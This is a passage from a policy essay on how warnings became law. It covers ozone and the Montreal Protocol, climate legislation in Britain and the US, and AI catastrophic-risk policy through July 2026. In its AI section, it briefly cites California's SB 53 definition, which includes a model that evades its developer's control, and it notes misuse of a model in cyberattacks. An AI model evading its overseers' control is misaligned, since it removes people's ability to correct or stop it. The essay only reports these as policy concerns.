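Molina and Rowland asked people to stop buying CFC spray cans, and many in North America and Scandinavia did. Manufacturers already knew how to make roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane, so they could switch cheaply. The American government proposed a ban on most CFC spray cans in 1977 and brought it into force in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden also banned or restricted these cans.

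World emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had been growing steadily but stayed flat from 1975 to 1984. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit the boycott and the bans, though recessions in those years probably also reduced demand. Producers meanwhile promoted new uses, such as cleaning electronics, and emissions rose quickly again from 1985 to 1987. As with recombinant DNA and asteroids, authorities had acted on a warning where action was cheap, without restricting the chemicals' use in refrigeration and foam.

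In 1977 Congress also authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The law still mattered ten years later, after public interest had faded. State Department officials expected that if treaty talks failed, the courts would make the EPA limit CFCs in the United States alone, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). American companies therefore had a reason to want a treaty that also bound their foreign competitors.

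Ozone loss was already on an institutional agenda when news of the ozone hole arrived. In March 1985, 28 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation. It set no limits, which disappointed many people (IISD, *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*), but the meeting passed a resolution that let the United Nations Environment Programme start talks on a binding protocol (EARTH Magazine, *Benchmarks*).

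### Was the ozone hole decisive?

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, a drop no model had predicted. Chlorine in the stratosphere had tripled from its natural level without any visible effect. When it reached about two parts per billion, ozone began to collapse, so anyone waiting for ozone measurements to show a gradual decline would have had no warning.

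American satellites had been passing over Antarctica the whole time, but NASA did not publish its own ozone trends until August 1986. RealClimate (2017) attributes the delay to invalid figures from a research group at the South Pole, which had read the wrong channels on its instrument. In a simpler and popular version of the story, the satellites' computers threw away the lowest readings as errors.

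The American negotiators disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole mattered. Richard Benedick, who led the delegation, told the Senate that during the talks most scientists considered it an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. His book *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) describes the treaty as preventive action against "speculative future dangers". Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the treaty's trade rules, remembered the hole as "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). Andersen, who also worked on the treaty, calls the hole "good fortune" in IGSD's *Lessons from the Stratospheric Ozone Layer Protection for Climate*.

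Benedick was urging senators to act on climate change before all the evidence was in, so he had a motive to play down the hole. Reinstein's view also has support from the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, who argues in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) that people had pictured ozone loss as a slow thinning, and that the hole made it urgent.

But the ozone hole cannot explain the treaty's final terms. At the end of April 1987, two years after the hole's discovery, negotiators in Geneva agreed in principle to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels and then cut them by 20% (*The World*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). In September they agreed to a 50% cut. No decisive finding about the hole came out between those dates. An expedition was flying through the Antarctic stratosphere while diplomats finished the treaty, but it announced its first results about two weeks after the signing.

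Much of the change happened in Washington. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed a second cut. That May, the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first been sceptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the cost, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths. Opponents hurt their case by suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, which the public ridiculed. On June 18 President Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within a week he had approved every position that the State Department and the EPA wanted.

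Nobody knows exactly what persuaded Reagan. Benedick credited George Shultz, the secretary of state. According to TIME, Shultz suggested to filmmakers that Reagan's skin surgery and love of the outdoors had helped him see the danger. That would fit Krueger's theory about leaders' self-interest. But Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, remembered that Reagan became more supportive once he knew that business was in favor and that alternatives would have a market.

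In September 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. The discovery may have influenced them, but they also had commercial reasons. They had complained since the spray can ban that European producers had an unfair advantage, and DuPont and others were working on substitutes. European governments resisted controls longer. Benedick recalls that his team came across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

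The ozone hole was still a focusing event in the sense used here, because its discovery revealed possible harm, even though the loss had built up over several years and had no known victims. The discovery probably led governments to negotiate sooner, but that isn't enough to support the disaster view, since many of them had already agreed that talks could begin. Steadily accumulating evidence doesn't explain the 1987 decision either. Thirty years of measurements had found no statistically clear ozone loss outside the polar regions, and the few records of ground-level ultraviolet light showed a decrease.

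The Antarctic ozone hole also appeared well after the 1974 warning about CFCs. Atmospheric chlorine was about two parts per billion in the early 1970s, close to the level at which Antarctic ozone began to collapse. If governments had ended CFC production soon after the warning, the hole might never have formed.

### A treaty that governments could tighten

The 1987 Montreal Protocol could not have saved the ozone layer without later changes. It covered only five CFCs and three halons, chemicals used mainly in fire extinguishers. Halving CFC production would still have let chlorine accumulate. Scientists soon concluded that even holding chlorine at its late-1980s level, about three parts per billion, would make the Antarctic ozone loss permanent.

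Negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol to be changed over time. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) calls this approach "start and strengthen". Governments first accept modest limits, then tighten them as scientists learn more and companies develop substitutes. Three standing panels report regularly on the science, the effects of ozone loss, and technology. Members can speed up cuts to a chemical the treaty already covers without ratifying a new agreement, and the faster schedule binds even members that object. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

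This arrangement already existed in March 1988, when an international review concluded that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Benedick says the review implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", while Grundmann says it did not settle why ozone was declining worldwide. Both may be right, because the Antarctic expedition had given strong evidence that chlorine caused the hole, while the global decline was harder to explain. In June 1990 in London, 93 countries agreed to end production of most of these chemicals by 2000. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

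The technology panel included people from the companies that made and used the chemicals. Reinstein recalls that in 1990 someone proposed controlling every form of the solvent trichloroethane. He asked the industry experts in the room, who said that one form did not affect ozone and had different uses, so the negotiators left it out. The companies could have used this access to delay controls, but once DuPont and its rivals had substitutes to sell, they gained from a firm date for ending CFCs.

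Trade rules gave governments a reason to join the treaty. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, and they planned restrictions on products containing those chemicals. Reinstein says the aim was to show countries such as South Korea that they would not profit by staying out and selling cheaper refrigerators. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, received money from a fund.

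World production of ozone-depleting substances fell 98%, from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 tons in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state sometime after 2060.

Ozone is therefore only a partial exception to the finding that warnings succeed only where action is cheap. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production and could earn money from the replacements. The Option Space, which lists an available solution among its five conditions for a treaty after a shock, says that alternatives were already available in 1987, but Benedick says the targets were at first beyond the best available technology. Companies knew which chemicals might work, but most had not produced them commercially, and the treaty gave them a reason to invest. A solution may therefore only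 need to be plausible when a policy window opens.

### How climate change reached governments

Carbon dioxide had a much longer record, and its concentration has risen every year since measurements began at Mauna Loa in 1958. Scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about it in 1965, and in 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling it would warm the Earth by between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Governments paid for research and attended conferences but did not limit emissions, as one would expect when an indicator measures only the cause of a problem.

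On June 23, 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the world was warming and that the warming was more than natural variation. Washington was sweltering, and a severe drought was killing crops across the Midwest. Senator Timothy Wirth, who organised the hearing, later said he had looked for a date that was likely to be hot. Hansen's statement made front pages, and the heat made it believable to many Americans. No single summer can prove a trend, and Hansen did not claim that warming had caused the drought.

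The attention led to bills and further hearings but no limits on emissions. Benedick thinks it also did some harm. He says some environmental groups exaggerated after that summer, industry then fought back, and the public lost interest when disasters did not follow quickly. He offers no polling for this, but the sequence resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle. Campaigners who link a slow-developing danger to a spell of bad weather risk losing attention when the weather improves.

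Two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in November 1988, but the idea for it predates the heatwave. Benedick says he recommended such a body in the summer of 1987, while preparing for Montreal. Some officials who usually opposed environmental policy supported him because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, which environmental groups feared. Hundreds of scientists write each IPCC assessment by reviewing published research, and governments approve its summary line by line. A new assessment appears every five to eight years, regardless of recent weather. People who propose scientific panels on AI often use the IPCC as their model.

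The IPCC's first report, in 1990, led to negotiations on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. It requires governments to report their emissions and to meet every year, but does not bind them to specific cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for richer countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and is supposed to make it stricter over time.

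These reports and meetings have been good at attracting attention. Carter and Jacobs, whose work is discussed below, chart British newspaper coverage of climate change from 2000 to 2011. It peaked around four planned events: the G8 summit of July 2005, the publication of an economic review in October 2006, the IPCC report of early 2007 and the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. A standing body can apparently create news on a timetable, which is useful when a danger produces few sudden events.

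The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024, while CFC emissions fell sharply. Some countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions, and the global total would probably have risen further without climate policies. Grundmann argues that CFCs were easier to cut because they were a small part of the economy, whereas energy, transport, farming and housing all produce greenhouse gases. Governments could ban CFCs and tell whether the ban had worked. They cannot do the same with carbon dioxide, and they disagree about what would count as success.

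Grundmann argues in *Ozone and climate* that people learned the wrong lesson from ozone. He says ambitious policy doesn't require scientific consensus, although the IPCC's designers assumed it did. The timing of the Montreal Protocol supports him, since governments acted while scientists still disagreed. The IPCC has made the problem of climate change harder to deny, but it does not reduce what anyone would have to pay to solve it.

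CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the ozone treaty has slowed warming. Andersen and colleagues estimate that it will have avoided 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming by mid-century. Their estimate assumes that emissions would otherwise have grown by at least 3% a year, which they call an extreme scenario.

### How Britain adopted a climate law without a disaster

In early 2006 the British government admitted in its published climate programme that it would miss its own target of cutting carbon dioxide by 20% by 2010. The target was a manifesto promise with no legal force, so ministers began calling it an aspiration. Less than three years later, Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which made much larger cuts a legal duty. In *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, Carter and Jacobs use interviews with ministers, officials and campaigners to explain the change. Jacobs advised Gordon Brown on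 climate policy at the time, which gave him unusual access but also a stake in how people judge the policy.

The proposal came from Friends of the Earth, which launched a campaign called the Big Ask in May 2005. Its only demand was a law that set binding yearly targets. By the end of September 2006, the campaign had persuaded 412 MPs, nearly two thirds of the House of Commons, to sign a motion in favour.

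David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to change his party's image and endorsed the campaign on September 1. Within six weeks, David Miliband, the Labour environment secretary, announced a bill. Miliband said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Cameron's support also helped Miliband inside the Cabinet, because his colleagues no longer feared that the opposition would attack them over the cost.

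Carter and Jacobs call this a "competitive consensus", in which each party tries to look greener than the others. The parties were competing for a reputation and for the approval of campaign groups, rather than for a large bloc of voters. Even at the height of this competition, only 5 to 10% of people named the environment among the main issues facing the country. Such competition is one way around the problem that prevention wins few votes, but it depends on leaders finding the subject useful to their image.

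Ministers also created some of the pressure they then responded to. Brown encouraged environmental groups to organise a mass campaign, and Tony Blair encouraged business leaders to write him a public letter demanding tougher policy. Brown had also commissioned a study from the economist Nicholas Stern, who concluded in October 2006 that unchecked warming would cost 5–20% of the world's output each year, while prevention would cost about 1%. As in Reagan's Cabinet, government economists found that a precaution would cost less than the damage it prevented, which weakened the position of opponents who relied on economic arguments.

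Carter and Jacobs call the G8 summit, the Stern Review and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* focusing events, but these events do not meet Birkland's definition because they were planned and did no harm. Friends of the Earth began its campaign nearly two years after Britain's deadly heatwave of 2003, and the severe floods of summer 2007 came after ministers had published a draft bill. The Climate Change Act is therefore good evidence that a government can make a large commitment without a disaster. However, most of the costs lay years ahead, which made the Act easier to support, and only a handful of MPs voted against it.

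### The parts of the Climate Change Act

The Act's long-term target was originally to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised it to 100%, or net zero, which means that removals must balance any remaining emissions.

A distant target alone would let each government leave the work to its successors. It also wouldn't limit emissions in the years before the deadline, which would do much of the damage because carbon dioxide accumulates. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and has to reach 20 in 40 years. If it cuts steadily, it will emit about 2,400 units on the way. If it waits until the last moment, it will emit about 4,000, or two thirds more, and still meet the target.

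The UK's Climate Change Act limits total emissions over five-year periods, called carbon budgets. Friends of the Earth had asked for annual targets, but a five-year total allows emissions to rise in a year with a cold winter or a strong economy. Ministers have to set each budget about twelve years before it begins so that companies can plan, which means the politicians who set a budget will rarely have to meet it. The first budget, for 2008 to 2012, allowed 3,018 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the sixth, for 2033 to 2037, allows 965 million.

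The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each carbon budget. Ministers may choose a different level but have to publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government has to reply by a fixed date. Before COVID-19, the British government had no such duty for its pandemic planning.

Ministers must also produce policies that will meet the carbon budgets, and others can challenge those policies in court. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy did not adequately explain how it would meet the budgets, and in 2024 it found the replacement plan unlawful too. Friends of the Earth was among the groups that brought both cases. The judges could order ministers to write a better plan, but they did not choose the policies.

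The law and the new bodies around it kept the policy window open for longer than Kingdon's theory predicts. Before 2006 the Treasury and the trade department largely controlled energy policy, and both preferred to rely on carbon prices. A new energy and climate department then took over much of it. One official told Carter and Jacobs that ministers "felt they couldn't really do less" than the committee recommended. The coalition government that took office in 2010 accepted the committee's next carbon budget despite objections from the Treasury. But Carter and Jacobs think the window closed in 2012 and 2013, when Conservative MPs turned against climate policy and the government promoted new gas power stations, although the Act remained in force.

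### Whether the committee made a difference

Britain's emissions in 2024 were about half their 1990 level, and the country met its first three carbon budgets, but the Act was only partly responsible. Emissions had already fallen by about a fifth before it passed, mainly because power companies replaced coal with gas, and the financial crisis made the early budgets easier to meet. European rules also pushed Britain towards renewable energy. The closure of its last coal power station in 2024 was probably due more to a carbon tax and pollution rules than to the committee, though the budgets gave ministers a reason to keep those policies.

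Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan (2021) studied the committee's influence on parliamentary debate. They found that members of all the main parties used its analysis as a trusted source of information, often to argue for stronger policy. This is good evidence that the committee supplies a common set of facts, but weaker evidence that it affects decisions, because a politician may quote the committee to support a view they already held. Fankhauser had also been a member of the committee for several years.

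Many other countries have created climate councils. Some consist of independent scientists with their own staff, while others bring together unions, employers and campaigners or sit inside a ministry. A government may find it easy to ignore a council if it doesn't have to respond to the council's advice, and it can abolish one that annoys it. Canada's government closed its National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy in 2013, after the body published advice favouring a carbon price.

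In Australia, Tony Abbott's government, elected in 2013, repealed the carbon price and also tried to abolish the country's climate adviser, the Climate Change Authority, but could not get the bill through the Senate. The authority survived with few staff and little influence. After a change of government in 2022, a new climate law gave it a central role again. The authority's legal status had not protected Australia's climate policy, but it meant the new government already had an adviser in place.

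### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In Britain, competition between parties now works partly against climate policy. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said in March 2025 that the country could not reach net zero by 2050 without serious harm to living standards. That October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which her party had supported in opposition and strengthened in government. Theresa May, who introduced the net zero target as prime minister, called the promise a "catastrophic mistake". Reform UK, which led national opinion polls for much of 2025, also wants to abandon the target. The Labour government kept the Act, and in February 2025 the committee recommended an 87% cut in emissions by 2040.

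The United States has no equivalent law, and its climate policies depend more on who is president. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement for the second time. In July Congress ended or shortened many of the clean energy tax credits it had approved in 2022. In January 2026 Trump announced that the country would also leave the 1992 convention and the IPCC. The following month, the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

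Governments sometimes cut off support for climate and ozone research, even when a law required the work. A 1990 American law requires a national climate assessment every four years, but in April 2025 the administration dismissed the hundreds of volunteers writing the next one. Benedick says that in 1985 the British government, which opposed limits on CFCs, stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole. The American chemical industry's trade association paid instead, because it wanted to settle the question.

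Other obstacles did slow the reversal. Before revoking its finding, the EPA had to propose the change, hold hearings and answer public comments, which took more than six months. Opponents could then challenge the revocation in court. Changing the tax credits required another act of Congress, and companies that had built factories because of them lobbied to keep some. These obstacles forced the administration to defend each decision in public, though they did not save the policies.

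The British Act has so far done more, because ministers have had to return to emissions every year, under governments that cared about them to very different degrees. A majority in Parliament can still vote to repeal it. But a government that wants to abandon the present target has to say so openly and win that vote, whereas in 2006 ministers dropped a target by renaming it an aspiration.

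## How catastrophic AI risk reached governments before July 2026

When the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, no government had a legal duty to keep reviewing AI risk, and few had seriously considered that AI might cause a catastrophe. In 2016, Obama administration officials concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff's study of 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, found minimal attention to focusing events or indicators that pointed to social and ethical problems. British ministers wrote in September 2021 that they took the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence seriously, but only briefly, in a strategy mostly about economic growth.

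By early July 2026 the European Union and three American states had adopted binding laws on the risk.

| Step | Date | Main prompt | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Product launch | Public attention |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | A stronger model, GPT-4 | Public attention |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Researchers' concern | Heads of government |
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | New models and expert warnings | Non-binding declaration, new institutes |
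| EU rules on systemic risk | Agreed December 2023 | ChatGPT, during talks on a wider law | Binding law |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Expert warnings, campaigners' proposal | Passed by legislators only |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | The veto and an expert report | Binding law |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Expert warnings, California's debate | Binding law |
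| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Probably the earlier state laws | Binding law |

None of these steps followed a publicly known AI incident that had killed large numbers of people or involved a serious loss of control. AI had done other harm, such as wrongful arrests based on faulty face recognition. The nearest thing to precursor harm came in November 2025, when the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model to attack about 30 organisations. New York's legislature had passed its bill five months earlier.

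### Whether ChatGPT's release was a focusing event

ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Product launches on that scale are rare, and most officials had no more warning of this one than the public did. The launch therefore meets Birkland's conditions of rarity, suddenness and simultaneous discovery.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats the release of ChatGPT as a focusing event, but also as a carefully staged media event. Planning alone shouldn't disqualify it as a focusing event, since the Soviet Union planned Sputnik and the launch still surprised almost everyone else. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and its staff later said the response surprised them too.

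ChatGPT also met Birkland's condition about harm, because writers and teachers could see within days how it might harm their work. It showed much less about catastrophic risk, because people could see that AI had improved but needed someone to explain why further improvement might be dangerous. ChatGPT's release was therefore a focusing event for AI in general, but it helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda only because researchers supplied that explanation.

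Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million people posted about ChatGPT in its first two months. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptical people joined later, while the early enthusiasts seldom changed their minds. Programmers and mathematicians tended to join early and approve, whereas people in writing jobs joined later and were warier. ChatGPT's release seems to have changed the debate largely by bringing in people who had previously ignored AI.

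Local American officials' views changed too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. But the second survey followed months of public warnings, so the results don't show how much of the change was due to ChatGPT and how much to the warnings. The officials mostly expected familiar harms, with 83% expecting more surveillance and 69% more misinformation.

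Members of Congress introduced 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191, up 440%, and enacted 14. Many of the enacted bills dealt with particular uses of AI, such as policing and fake videos in political advertising.

### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused and no government forced one to.

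On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about what to do could sign it.

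Politicians took up the warning quickly. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people judge risks, notes that existential risk from AI was discussed in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. In September European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the Parliament. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee in May that his industry might do the world significant harm, and had suggested licensing the most capable models. In December senators held a private forum on "doomsday scenarios". Catastrophic AI risk was by then on Congress's institutional agenda, but Congress passed no law on it.

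Experts also seem to have led the debate in Sweden. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. They preliminarily found that academics steered the discussion while politicians were relatively silent.

### The Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that promised light, "pro-innovation" regulation of AI. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and about two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach because policymakers perceived a crisis that threatened humanity. AI had not yet caused a catastrophe, and the perceived crisis consisted of new products and expert warnings.

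The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, building on a task force with £100 million of initial funding. The United States announced its own institute, and several other governments followed.

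### Binding rules in Europe and emergency planning in China

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's launch. The draft set rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) attributes policymakers' focus on general-purpose AI to ChatGPT's launch and rapid adoption. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, had begun work on the subject earlier in 2022, so the launch accelerated work already under way.

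France, Germany and Italy nearly removed binding rules for general-purpose AI models from the EU's AI Act in November 2023, partly to protect their own AI companies. Negotiators agreed on the rules the following month. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce risks that could spread widely through society. These duties took effect in August 2025.

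The EU's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists four catastrophic risks that the code recognises: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. The EU legislated fairly quickly because it was already negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared. An American legislator who wanted similar rules would have had to start a new bill.

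China's government also put the risk on its agenda without a disaster. Zhang and colleagues report that its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. A non-binding government framework, updated that September, lists preventing loss of control as a principle. Zhang and colleagues add that China's AI regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Listing a danger in an emergency plan is easy, and Britain's experience with pandemics suggests it doesn't guarantee preparation.

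### California, New York and Illinois

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

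Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he agreed with Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they reported that evidence of AI's potential to contribute to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control had grown since their March draft. Some of this evidence came from developers' own tests. Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, exactly a year after the veto.

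SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, will materially contribute to either of the following in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
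- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction. The law counts a single incident that injured 51 people as a catastrophe, while such an incident would be only precursor harm for the catastrophe that the 2023 statement described. Zhang and colleagues find the definition consistent with the scale of China's most severe category of natural disaster. The low threshold probably made the law easier to defend, because legislators could support it without believing that AI might kill everyone.

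SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It omits the audits and the liability for disasters that were in SB 1047. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

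New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

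The next large AI summit, in Paris that February, focused on investment, jobs and public uses of AI. Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, which about 60 other countries supported. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies kept testing models, so they survived the loss of political interest better than Biden's order did.

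The states' laws were harder to remove. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such laws generally remain in force unless Congress overrides them.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal legislation that covered child safety, energy costs, copyright, free speech and worker training. The White House also asked Congress to override state laws that burdened AI development. The framework included little on catastrophic risk beyond a recommendation that national security agencies have the expertise to understand the most capable models. It did not propose federal duties to replace those in California and New York law.

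The American reversals came after an election rather than after a finding that the danger was smaller. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had changed, while the problem and the proposals had stayed the same.

### What gets legislators' attention

Because Congress passed no general law, campaigners had to persuade state legislators, most of whom knew little about AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested how to get legislators' attention. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions. Each version contained a story, expert information or only a description of the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

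The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the basic description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Emphasizing competition worked as well as emphasizing ethics. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more.

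These are relative increases. If 3% of offices had responded to the basic email, for example, a 34% increase would bring the figure to about 4%. A click also doesn't mean that a hearing or a vote will follow.

Schiff and Schiff's summary of the experiment, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives two examples of the stories, one about rivalry between the United States and China and one about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a face recognition error. The stories were not about catastrophe, and Williams's arrest was a harm that had already happened, so the experiment doesn't show that a story about a future disaster would have done as well.

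*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The authors work for campaign and policy organisations and favour stronger regulation, and their result would not obviously please people who warn of extinction.

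Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches rose in late August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Search trend data usually show interest relative to its peak, so "near zero" may only mean low compared with that August. Still, governments did most of their early work on catastrophic AI risk without much public demand for it. This fits Jonathan Wiener's expectation that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes.

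### The objection that catastrophe distracts from present harms

Many critics think governments should not have given catastrophic risk so much attention. In June 2023 *Nature* argued in an editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and called for serious discussion of the harms AI was already doing. A House of Lords committee later judged the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse images. But the committee also thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which argues that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk neglects people in poorer countries whom AI already harms.

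Other critics focus on who benefits from the alarm. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, say that industry leaders spread it because a product that might end civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. They call the alarm "sophisticated marketing hype" and argue that it presents AI as a single agent with a will of its own, which hides the decisions of the companies that build and sell it and strengthens those companies' influence over regulation. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, likewise argue that ChatGPT's launch helped large technology companies gain power in policymaking.

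The claim about distraction is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk with short introductions, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

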